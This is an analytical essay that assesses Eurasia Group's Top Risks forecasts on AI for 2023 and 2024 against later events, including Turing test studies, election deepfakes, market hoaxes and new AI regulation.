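# Eurasia Group's year-end reviews of its Top Risks reports and its record on AI, 2023 to 2026

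## How Eurasia Group reviews its own forecasts

Eurasia Group is a consultancy that advises companies and investors on how politics may affect their business. The political scientist Ian Bremmer founded it in 1998 and is still its president. Each January, Bremmer and the firm's chairman, Cliff Kupchan, publish *Top Risks*, a report that ranks ten political risks for the year ahead. A review of how the ten risks turned out follows around the turn of the next year, usually from GZERO Media, a news company that Eurasia Group owns and Bremmer also heads.

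Artificial intelligence has been on the list every year since 2023. "Weapons of mass disruption" ranked third that year, "Ungoverned AI" fourth in 2024, "AI unbound" eighth in 2025 and "AI eats its users" eighth in 2026. Eurasia Group has reviewed its 2023, 2024 and 2025 lists, and each review includes a short prose verdict on the AI risk, without a grade or a number. Project Syndicate lists Bremmer as a member of the executive committee of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, so he has both made forecasts about AI governance (the laws, standards and agreements that aim to control AI) and taken part in it.

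### What a place on the list means

In Big Think's video *The 10 biggest world threats of 2023, ranked*, Bremmer explains that Eurasia Group ranks risks by impact, imminence and likelihood together, but he gives no weights. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore rank above a nearly certain nuisance. *Top Risks 2023* ranked "Iran in a corner" fifth, although Bremmer and Kupchan wrote there that the chance of regime collapse in Iran was low. They would have looked far-sighted if the regime had fallen, but its survival did not count against their forecast.

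Each report also lists "red herrings", risks that Eurasia Group thinks other people overrate. These are often easier to check than the main list, because calling a risk a red herring amounts to claiming that something will not happen.

Because the ranking mixes three things, a reviewer can criticize a risk's position without assessing the forecast itself. Looking back on 2023, Bremmer thought inflation had deserved a place on the list, but not fourth place. A year later, GZERO's reviewer thought China's weak economy could have ranked fourth in 2024 instead of sixth. These are reasonable remarks about priorities, but they don't show whether a prediction came true.

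### From loose essays to fixed verdicts

Eurasia Group has reviewed its own forecasts since at least December 2018, when Bremmer and Willis Sparks, then the firm's Global Macro Director, discussed that year's list in a video, Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2018* (2018). GZERO Media's *Reviewing the Top Risks of 2020* was a loose essay in which a senior writer discussed four of the ten risks and encouraged readers to judge the report as a whole for themselves. Bremmer and Kupchan had not foreseen COVID-19, which upended the year, though hardly anyone had in the first days of January 2020. The writer argued that the pandemic had mainly made the listed risks worse, which may be true but is a lenient way to treat the largest event of the year.

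GZERO Media's *A look back at "Top Risks 2022"* reviewed the 2022 list in a similar way. It listed all ten headlines, then sorted a handful of the firm's forecasts into right and wrong. Bremmer reviewed the 2023 list himself, writing in the first person in *Hold us accountable*. He went through the risks one at a time, giving the forecast on Russia a "check and check" and admitting that the one on inflation had mostly failed.

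The format has since settled. GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* has two paragraphs for every risk, headed "the argument", which restates the forecast, and "the verdict". GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* keeps the same format. It was published by 24 December 2025, when RealClearWorld's *Top Risks of 2025, Reviewed* (2025) linked to it.

Insiders write these reviews. The 2020 essay calls Bremmer "my boss" and discloses that its writer had worked on the *Top Risks* reports for 16 years. The 2022 and 2024 reviews include similar notes, giving 18 and 20 years, and the 2024 note names the writer as Willis Sparks. The matching timelines suggest that the same person wrote all three. Someone who has helped with the reports for two decades usefully knows what a phrase was meant to convey, but also has a stake in how accurate it looks later. The disclosure lets readers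 allow for that stake, though it doesn't remove it.

Bremmer also records short video reviews. GZERO Media's summary of the 2025 video differs from the written review on Iran and Ukraine. The written review calls the Iran forecast "dead on the money" because the report predicted Israeli and American strikes, which came in the 12-day war. The video summary lists Iran among the report's shortfalls because the country stayed stable at home. It also counts the lack of a ceasefire in Ukraine as a shortfall, while the written review mentions this in passing and calls the Russia risk prescient. The two accounts agree on the facts but differ over which claims within a forecast should count, and a prose verdict leaves that choice to its writer.

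### What the reviewers admit, and what drops out

The reviews admit misses, including large ones. At the start of 2022, Russia had at least 70,000 troops on Ukraine's border. In *Risk 5* (2022), Eurasia Group expected that diplomacy would "probably avert military confrontation", and added that it was "a very close call". Russia invaded the following month. GZERO's writer listed this first among the report's errors and noted that, by missing the invasion, Bremmer and Kupchan had also missed the flight of millions of Ukrainians, having listed a migration crisis in Europe as one of the year's red herrings.

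Under "Energy crunch" in its 2023 list, Eurasia Group forecast that oil would rise above $100 a barrel by the end of the year. By Bremmer's account, the price peaked just under $95 and later moved between $75 and $80, as China's economy slowed and American production grew. He called the forecast the report's "biggest miss". For 2025, Eurasia Group predicted a "US-China breakdown", an unmanaged decoupling of the two economies. GZERO Media judged this the year's least accurate prediction because, after China restricted exports of critical minerals, Donald Trump recognised the danger to the United States and the two governments began to manage their quarrel.

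Other verdicts are softer. In the 2024 review, the war in the Middle East was "dead-on but could have been much more destructive", the American election might have gone far worse if an assassin's bullet had not missed, and the fight over critical minerals would deserve its place more in the next two or three years. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar on his decades of research into expert forecasting, Philip Tetlock (2015) describes both kinds of defence. The "close-call counterfactual" defence is that the predicted event almost happened, and the "off-on-timing" defence is that it will happen later. Tetlock thinks the timing defence sometimes has merit. One expert in his studies forecast in 1992 that Russia and Ukraine would be at war by 1997, with Crimea at the centre, and scored terribly for a prediction that looked remarkable in 2014. But a forecast for a single calendar year has a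 deadline, and a reviewer who ignores it is no longer judging the original forecast. GZERO's verdict on AI for 2025, that the forecast was "a bit early", is also a timing defence.

Omitting a verdict is more serious than giving a soft one. In the 2022 review, GZERO's writer printed the headline of the second risk on that year's list but never came back to it. This was the year's technology risk, "Technopolar world", the idea that a few big technology companies, rather than governments, rule digital space. Eurasia Group's *Risk 2* (2022) made many predictions that could have been checked twelve months later. It predicted that the EU would pass new laws to curb some of big tech's practices, but that none would reduce the companies' profits or influence any time soon. It also predicted that disinformation would get worse before the American midterm elections, and that people would spend much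 of their time online in the "metaverse", a more immersive version of the web that ran increasingly on blockchain payments. Companies and governments, it said, would fail to unite on data privacy, cybersecurity and the safe and ethical use of AI.

The article also omits five other risks on that list, namely Iran, the green transition, "Empty lands", the culture wars and Turkey. Nothing suggests concealment, since the same article acknowledges the much more embarrassing error on Ukraine. The omissions result from letting a reviewer choose which forecasts to discuss. The later reviews go through the list entry by entry, so they cover every risk, but they can still leave out a claim within one. The 2023 forecast "TikTok boom" was that young people organising online would make life harder for multinational companies. Bremmer's entry on it covers Gen Z, the war in Gaza and Joe Biden's campaign,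 but not multinationals.

### Why the forecasts are hard to score

Suppose someone wanted to replace these verdicts with a number. The usual tool is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A single score means little, but the average over dozens of questions shows whether the forecaster's confidence was justified.

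Bremmer and Kupchan's reports mostly give no probabilities to put into the formula, so the score depends on how a reader interprets the wording. In the sentence on Ukraine, a reader who stresses "a very close call" might take "probably" to mean a 55% chance that diplomacy would hold, and after the invasion would score the forecast at 0.30, not much worse than a coin flip. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 90% would score it at 0.81. According to Tetlock, people who see "could" or "might" in isolation take it to mean anything from about a 10% to an 85% chance, and he argues that such language lets pundits appear to risk being wrong without doing so.

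Confusion of this kind has also done harm outside punditry. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recall that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the odds of success at the Bay of Pigs at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouragement. To test whether numerical probabilities are informative in world politics, Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded the percentages to match the vaguer scales that analysts use, with seven, three or two levels of likelihood, and compared the accuracy before and after. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, whatever the scoring rule and over both short and long time horizons.

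The same researchers also set out a respectable case for vague words. Numbers can make a gut feeling look rigorous, and experts tend towards overconfidence, so vague words might even protect them from their own extremes. The result is evidence against this, at least for the questions in the data. But the organisers had worded those questions precisely enough for a judge to settle each one later, and many *Top Risks* forecasts are not that precise. Tetlock calls this standard the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question yes or no without asking what it meant. A forecast of oil above $100 a barrel by December more or less passes. The 2024 forecast that China's economy would "underperform" fails because it has no stated benchmark, and adding a probability would not fix that.

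Eurasia Group chooses to write its January reports without numerical probabilities, though it has used them elsewhere. Its *2022 Top Geopolitical Risks* (2022), a set of slides from the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, gave a long conflict there a 55% chance and two other scenarios 30% and 15%.

In the conclusion to Eurasia Group's 2023 *Top Risks* report, Bremmer and Kupchan write that "it's not about prediction". They say an analyst begins with an accurate picture of the world as it is, which rules out more futures than any crystal ball could, and they call *Top Risks* "the art of what's not possible". Tetlock had already heard a similar defence. More than 90% of the well-known pundits his side invited to a forecasting tournament declined, and some said they weren't in the prediction business, a defence Tetlock calls wrongheaded.

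The reply has some merit. At the same seminar, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that part of a good columnist's job is to find out what the questions are, and Tetlock agreed that forecasting needs such people. A list that ranks AI third among the world's risks may be worth reading just for the questions it raises. But the reply doesn't excuse the forecasts from being checked. Saying that something is impossible is a prediction, and often a precise one. *Top Risks 2023* (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2023) described Russian missile or drone strikes on NATO territory as unlikely that year, which anyone could verify. The firm's web page for the report also describes it as an "annual forecast", and the report's conclusion ends with a promise to come back in December and see how its forecasts had done.

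Outside critics have mostly focused on Bremmer rather than the lists. A 2022 book review in The New Republic said that he had been wrong about a great deal while always sounding sure, and quoted Aaron Timms, writing in The Baffler, on his fondness for predictions "with a 100 percent probability of success". One of its examples was his assurance that Jair Bolsonaro posed no institutional risk to Brazil. The review selected bad calls without counting good ones, so it doesn't measure his overall accuracy. But it is relevant to a verdict from the end of 2022, when GZERO's writer credited the firm with foreseeing a peaceful transfer of power in Brazil. Within two weeks, on 8 January 2023, Brazilians who believed that the election had been stolen stormed government buildings, which Bremmer likened to the attack on the US Capitol. Power had already been transferred, but the verdict was written too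 early to account for the riot.

Stratfor, another forecasting company, also reviews its own forecasts and publishes a yearly scorecard. Its *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026) calls the exercise "a candid internal assessment". Tetlock's forecasting tournaments had neutral judges, whereas both companies grade themselves.

Readers can still test forecasts like these, but it takes more work. They can start with the original January text, rather than a reviewer's paraphrase, and pick out the claims specific enough for later events to show them true or false. A forecast of $100 oil qualifies, but the headline "Energy crunch" could seem right in almost any year. Readers can then check which of those claims the firm's verdict addressed, and compare each claim with what had happened by 31 December, marking anything that came true afterwards as late. Among the AI forecasts, the 2023 one is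 the natural first case because Bremmer judged it the call on which the firm had been "furthest ahead of the curve".

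## The 2023 forecast: generative AI as a weapon of mass disruption

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 3 January 2023, Bremmer and Kupchan published "Weapons of mass disruption", their forecast about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. They said ChatGPT had come up with the title in under five seconds.

Bremmer and Kupchan argued that once anyone could make convincing content from a few sentences of instruction, the amount of content would grow exponentially and most people would no longer be able to tell what was true. Social media companies, which profit from attention, would spread this content, and trust would erode in politics and commerce. Populists would use generative AI to campaign, autocrats to watch their citizens and spread propaganda, and saboteurs to attack companies. In *Aging autocrats and tech bros*, a video released the same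 day, Bremmer (2023) added that the danger was greatest for "brittle democracies" in the developing world and smaller for countries with strong institutions, such as the United States and Germany.

Four of the claims can be compared with what happened in 2023:

- Language models such as GPT-3 and the forthcoming GPT-4 would "reliably pass the Turing test".
- Most citizens would find it impossible to reliably distinguish fact from fiction.
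- Political actors would use AI bots in the early US primary season and in elections in Spain and Pakistan, while Russia would aim AI-backed influence operations at NATO countries, most obviously at Poland's parliamentary election.
- Impersonation and fake content would cause corporate scandals, share selloffs and wider market moves.

### Passing for human

The Turing test comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Many experiments use a simpler version, in which the interrogator talks to only one partner and decides whether it is human. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

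Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran the simpler version on a public website in the year of the forecast. Their paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), analysed 4,730 conversations of up to five minutes. Interrogators judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of its games, and real people to be human in 66% of theirs. GPT-3.5, a successor to the GPT-3 that Bremmer and Kupchan had named, passed as human in at most 20% of its games, slightly below the 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

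Whether GPT-4 passed the Turing test depends on the standard. It met Turing's, which works out to fooling interrogators 30% of the time. It also roughly matched the 50% expected by chance, though a machine could reach that if interrogators were merely guessing. It fell well short of real people, and Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous. The word "reliably" is harder to defend, because GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on its instructions. The most successful instructions were to be young, sassy, careless about spelling and bad at maths.

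The same researchers, Jones and Bergen, then ran a controlled experiment with hypotheses fixed in advance. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. Turing's original format, with a person and a machine side by side, is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare them. GPT-4-Turbo failed a test of this kind with no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025).

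Newer models were the first to robustly pass the Turing test in its original format. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture. Without that persona, the figure fell to 36%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reported that another model passed in Finnish, although the experimenters had expected the language and culture to give it away. Judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

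Judged by the test's original format, Bremmer and Kupchan were right about the direction of the technology but roughly two years early. They called the test a Rubicon for imitating human intelligence, but interrogators in the 2023 experiment mostly judged by style and personality, and seldom by knowledge or reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence about whether software could pose as a person online, which the forecast depended on, than about its intelligence.

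### Telling fact from fiction

The second claim is much harder to test. Bremmer and Kupchan did not say how often citizens would have to be fooled, or by what sort of material, and they assumed that more fake content would mean more deceived people. Researchers disagree about that assumption. Some argue that most people get their news from mainstream outlets, so an increase in the supply or quality of fakes has little effect on them. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reply that a small group of believers can have a disproportionate effect on politics, and that messages on WhatsApp and Telegram are hard for researchers to count. These are good reasons not to dismiss the danger, but they do not show that most citizens had lost the ability to tell true from false by the end of 2023.

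The broader worry about trust has better support, some of it from a case involving a real recording. Audio leaked in April 2023 captured Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent official in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging his colleagues. He dismissed the clips as machine-generated, but independent researchers found that at least one was authentic. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023) treats the case as an example of the "liar's dividend", the advantage that people caught on tape gain once everyone knows tapes can be faked. Bremmer and Kupchan did not describe this mechanism, although it fits their argument well.

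### Fakes in the year's elections

Between June 2022 and May 2023, Freedom House found people using AI to distort information on political or social issues in at least 16 of the 70 countries it studies. It considers this an undercount because fakes are hard to verify. Even so, older methods were far more common, with pro-government commentators manipulating online discussion in 47 countries. The closest match to the forecast's "low-cost armies of human-like bots" was in Kyrgyzstan, where one group reportedly paid $350,000 for an AI-generated network that created 150 fake profiles a day. Political parties there were also hiring bloggers and high-school pupils to post propaganda.

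The prediction about the American primaries came true in a modest form. Accounts affiliated with the campaigns of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis, rivals for the Republican nomination, shared videos with AI-generated content to attack each other. One video placed three fabricated images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public face of the government's COVID-19 response, beside three genuine photographs. The videos were otherwise ordinary attack ads, and they came from campaign accounts that supporters and opponents could recognise.

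The forecast had mixed results in the other countries Bremmer and Kupchan had named. In Pakistan, the former prime minister Imran Khan shared an AI-generated video in May 2023 of a woman facing down riot police, to suggest that Pakistani women stood with him against the military. The country's election did not take place until February 2024. Spain voted in July 2023, and no AI fake from that campaign attracted much international attention. In Poland, the best-known case came from a domestic party, whereas Bremmer and Kupchan had focused on Russia. The opposition party Civic Platform used a synthetic version of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's voice in an advertisement.

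More striking cases came from countries missing from the forecast. In Argentina, both leading presidential candidates, Javier Milei and Sergio Massa, created and spread deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video that pass for a real person) of each other, according to *Examining the Implications of Deepfakes for Election Integrity* (2024). Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the vote. Both quickly denied it, but the clip appeared during the pre-election silence, when Slovak media may not discuss election news. Tens of thousands of people heard it, according to Kőváry Sólymos (2023) in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had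 promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

De Nadal and Jančárik think it is too simple to call this the first election swung by a deepfake, as some commentators did. The result looked like a late upset because Šimečka led in the exit polls, but that was probably because Fico's distrustful supporters were reluctant to talk to pollsters. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half already believed stories about election manipulation. The recording about fraud matched what many of its listeners already thought, and prominent politicians helped to spread it. Nobody has shown how many votes it changed, if any.

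Slovakia belongs to NATO, and Bremmer and Kupchan had said that countries besides Poland would be vulnerable to Russian operations. They deserve some credit for this, though a warning that "others" may be targets is almost impossible to get wrong. Bremmer's remark about brittle democracies holds up better. Low trust in its institutions made Slovakia susceptible, even though it is an EU member and not a developing country. A study from The Alan Turing Institute, which King's College London summarised, found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, so AI fakes were not routine in elections.

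### Companies and markets

The best-known test of the forecast about markets came on the morning of 22 May 2023, when a picture of black smoke beside the Pentagon, apparently AI-generated, spread from Facebook to Twitter. The Russian state network RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and a paid account called Bloomberg Feed, which had no connection with Bloomberg News, shared it there with large audiences. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) described the episode as possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market.

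According to Fox Business' *Fake Pentagon explosion image goes viral on Twitter, sparking further AI concerns*, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.26% between 10:06 and 10:09 and was positive again by 10:11, about a quarter of an hour before the local fire service posted its denial at 10:27. A hoax of this kind also didn't require AI. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account, reported a bomb and the possible injury of President Obama, and sent share prices on what Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, called "a wild ride".

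Two days after the Pentagon picture, a less famous case matched the forecast more closely. Shares in iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, fell by more than 9% during the day and closed 4.26% down after a chatbot-written article accusing it of illegally collecting users' data spread online. According to Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023), a user had asked the chatbot for "a warning of major risks for Iflytek". Based on the closing prices in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article for sudden share price* report, the shares were still about 4% below their earlier level on Friday, though other news may have contributed.

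The company lost a noticeable part of its value over machine-written falsehoods, as Bremmer and Kupchan had said companies would. But in both cases in May, a single item caused the damage, and human users and established accounts did most of the spreading. Bremmer and Kupchan had expected floods of posts, reviews and letters that imitated mass movements. In his video, Bremmer imagined bots causing something worse than the GameStop frenzy of 2021, when small investors organising online sent the retailer's shares soaring. Fake content did move markets in 2023, as predicted, but on a far smaller scale than the language of the forecast suggested.

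### Bremmer's verdict

Bremmer said the firm had been "furthest ahead of the curve" on AI. As evidence, he said that very few political leaders were thinking about AI's disruptive power at the start of 2023, but that by the end of the year decision-makers everywhere, especially in America, China and Europe, were preoccupied with its promise and dangers.

He can fairly claim to have been early. Ranking generative AI above inflation and Iran in the first week of January 2023, before OpenAI had released GPT-4, took some judgement, and clients who acted on it would have had a head start. But leaders' attention to AI is not evidence that it did the harm the report forecast, because they may pay attention to a danger that arrives years later or never. ChatGPT's popularity would also have made them pay attention whatever a consultancy had written.

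Bremmer switched to the future tense when he described the harm itself. AI "will enable disinformation on a massive scale", he wrote, and will fuel mistrust and empower demagogues. He was restating the forecasts for 2023 as forecasts for some later time. He did not mention the Turing test or the elections he and Kupchan had named. He also left out the Pentagon picture and the Slovak recording, which would have helped his case.

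The attention he cited counts against Bremmer and Kupchan's original claim that the destructive side of revolutionary technologies is "downplayed and usually ignored … until there's a crisis", because governments responded to AI in 2023 without waiting for a crisis.

### The guardrails of 2023

On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, to test their models before release and develop ways of marking AI-made content. On 26 October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the 39-member High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to advise on international AI governance. Four days later, President Biden signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to write guidance on AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump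 revoked the order in January 2025.

On 1 November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, many people at the summit thought the threat to democracy was the most significant one posed by AI at the time. On 8 December, EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act, a binding law that includes a duty to disclose deepfakes.

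Bremmer and Kupchan had written that American openness allowed these technologies to spread "without guardrails", and they predicted no response of this kind. Parts of that response were already visible. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Chinese rules on deepfakes took effect a week after the forecast appeared. In April 2023, Chinese regulators published draft rules that would require companies to undergo a security assessment before offering generative AI, according to Fortune (2023). By May, police in Gansu province had detained a man for allegedly using ChatGPT to invent a story that a train crash had killed nine workers, according to another article in Fortune (2023).

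China's rules also complicate the prediction that AI would be "a gift to autocrats". Beijing first treated chatbots as a threat, and regulators told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT out of their services. But the controls on domestic chatbots soon helped the government censor information. Freedom House found that Chinese models refused to discuss Tiananmen Square and repeated the Communist Party's claims about Taiwan.

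Most of the new guardrails in the West were not yet binding on 31 December. The companies' commitments carried no penalties, the Bletchley signatories accepted no specific obligations, and the AI Act was not yet law. Bremmer and Kupchan's description of an American industry with few binding limits therefore remained largely accurate, but their expectation that governments would neglect the issue did not. In his review, Bremmer cites the UN's interest as a sign of how far ahead the forecast had been, but does not mention that he sat on the UN's advisory body.

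## The 2024 forecast: ungoverned AI

By January 2024, governments had started to build the guardrails that Bremmer and Kupchan had not foreseen a year earlier. In their next AI forecast, "Ungoverned AI", released on 8 January, they predicted that these guardrails would prove too weak (Eurasia Group, 2024). They expected regulation to falter, tech companies to stay "largely unconstrained" and more powerful models to spread beyond governments' control. This time they disclosed Bremmer's seat on the UN's advisory body.

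Eurasia Group gave four causes for this gap between the technology and its rules:

- Politics: governments that disagree settle for the little they can all accept, which is also what tech companies don't see as a threat to their business.
- Inertia: leaders turn back to wars and the economy once AI stops being the topic of the moment, and only a major crisis regains their attention.
- Defection: companies and governments abandon voluntary agreements, or never join them, as the profits and strategic advantages of AI grow.
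- Technological speed: models improve faster than anyone can write rules for them.

Bremmer and Kupchan singled out two dangers for the year. One was disinformation, with four billion people due to vote. The other was the proliferation of advanced AI to new countries, companies and "rogue actors".

### Laws, treaties and promises

The EU did most to contradict the forecast. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024). European politicians finished the law in an election year, with a war on the EU's border, which counts against the predicted inertia. Bremmer and Kupchan also predicted that politics would leave "no requirements for assessing the impact of AI tools on populations" before release, and no agreement on how to treat open-source models, which anyone can download. The Act addresses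 both issues, though only in Europe. It makes public bodies and some companies assess the effect on people's rights before they first use certain high-risk systems, and it exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

They were not yet working, however. According to Casus Consulting's *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act Enters into Force*, the Act's bans would apply after six months, its rules for general-purpose models after twelve, and most of the rest from August 2026, so no company had to obey any of them in 2024. The delay gives some support to the argument about speed. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than a set amount of computing power. Six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which owed part of its ability to computing for longer before it answered. The training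 threshold doesn't count that extra computing.

The first binding international treaty on AI better supports the argument about politics. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted it on 17 May 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page records ten signatures on the opening day, 5 September, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Montenegro added an eleventh before the end of the year, but nobody ratified the treaty in 2024. It now has 21 signatures, but only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026, so it is not in force. The treaty also lets each government decide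 whether to apply its principles to private companies, which build most advanced AI, although every government must address the risks these companies create. Norway promised to apply the principles to them, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures".

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions by consensus, one led by the United States in March on safe and trustworthy AI, and one led by China in July on helping poorer countries develop the technology. In September, Bremmer's UN advisory body published its final report, which recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but no agency with enforcement powers. UN members accepted both ideas within days and set up the panel in 2025. Bremmer and Kupchan had written that a panel modelled on the UN's climate science body would be useful but would take time. They were right,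 although Bremmer's place on the advisory body put him in an unusually good position to predict this. The UN's work adds to the evidence that politics, rather than inertia, limited AI governance, because governments acted but achieved only modest results.

Defection is the cause with the least support from the events of 2024. Companies made more promises that year than they visibly abandoned. In February, Meta and dozens of others signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to help keep deceptive AI content from interfering with the year's votes. At a summit in Seoul in May, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The frameworks were not due until February 2025, so there was little chance that year to see whether the companies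 would keep their word. China's government attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, which fits the part of the forecast about refusing to join. Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order would also fit, but it came a few weeks after the year ended.

Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2025* cites this as a sign of slow talks, since even this limited agreement took more than a year to reach.

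The forecast's clearest success came in California. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures, such as risk assessments before release, for models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. Whatever the merits of his argument, the outcome fits what Bremmer and Kupchan had described under politics, with a rule failing once large companies saw it as a real constraint. Inertia doesn't explain the veto, because Newsom signed a series of narrower AI bills the same month. California passed a weaker successor, SB 53, in 2025.

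Government testing of new models also remained patchy, as predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but no American law required them or their competitors to allow such testing.

### Faster models, and more of them

Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that GPT-5 was "set to come out this year" and would be obsolete within months, but OpenAI did not release it until 7 August 2025. They were right to expect large improvements, though these came in other models. A chart in *Top Risks 2025* plots the scores of OpenAI's models on a set of abstract puzzles meant to measure progress towards human-like reasoning. It includes GPT-4o, o1 and o3, all of which OpenAI released or announced in 2024, and shows o3 approaching human performance.

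Bremmer and Kupchan also wrote that AI's capabilities were doubling "roughly every six months—three times faster than Moore's law". The comparison assumes the popular version of Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. AI capability has no comparable unit, and they named no measure. They may have had in mind the computing power used to train leading models, which the research group Epoch AI has estimated to double about every six months, but doubling that power does not double what a model can do. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that the length of the tasks AI could complete, mostly in software, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is a closer match to capability, and by this measure their figure was nearly right, though nobody could have checked it that way in January 2024.

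The prediction about proliferation mostly came true. In July 2024, Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model that competed with the best closed ones, and the French company Mistral released its own a day later. A state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates released new models in May, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released another strong open model at the end of the year. In January 2025, Eurasia Group wrote that anyone with basic technical skills could run a sophisticated language model on a personal device, often with minimal safeguards. Bremmer and Kupchan had also warned that open-source AI would help rogue actors develop and use new weapons. Their 2025 chapter on AI describes the spread of the models at length but cites no such weapon.

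### AI in the year's elections

In the boldest sentence of "Ungoverned AI", Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that "AI-created and algorithm-driven disinformation" was more likely than any other factor to precipitate a crisis in global democracy. Because this compares likelihoods, a year without such a crisis could not have disproved it. Evidence that other factors did more to upset democratic politics would count against it, though, and some of that evidence comes from the firm's affiliate, GZERO Media. In the review of 2024, GZERO Media gave high prices and slow growth a "featured role" in the votes against governments in India, South Africa, France, Britain, Japan and the United States.

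Several groups of researchers looked directly for AI's effect on elections. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of The Alan Turing Institute, studied the British, French and European Parliament elections in June and July 2024. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that CETaS confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the other two, and found no evidence that they had meaningfully affected the results. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) describes a Russian-linked operation that used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit its aims, but often left the instructions in the published text.

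CETaS found more in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* describes how CETaS researchers traced the spread of three well-known deepfakes. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans and showed no signs of being bots, and the video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Of the ten accounts that amplified it most, three belonged to news organisations and one to a fact-checker, and all four were trying to debunk it. Bremmer and Kupchan had expected "armies of AI-powered bots" to spread such fakes. In a survey, 48% of American respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, but people are poor judges of what changed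 their minds, and CETaS concluded that the fakes more probably reinforced existing beliefs.

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in a database the magazine WIRED had compiled on the year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 with actors, impersonators or editing software would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the American election, in which "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

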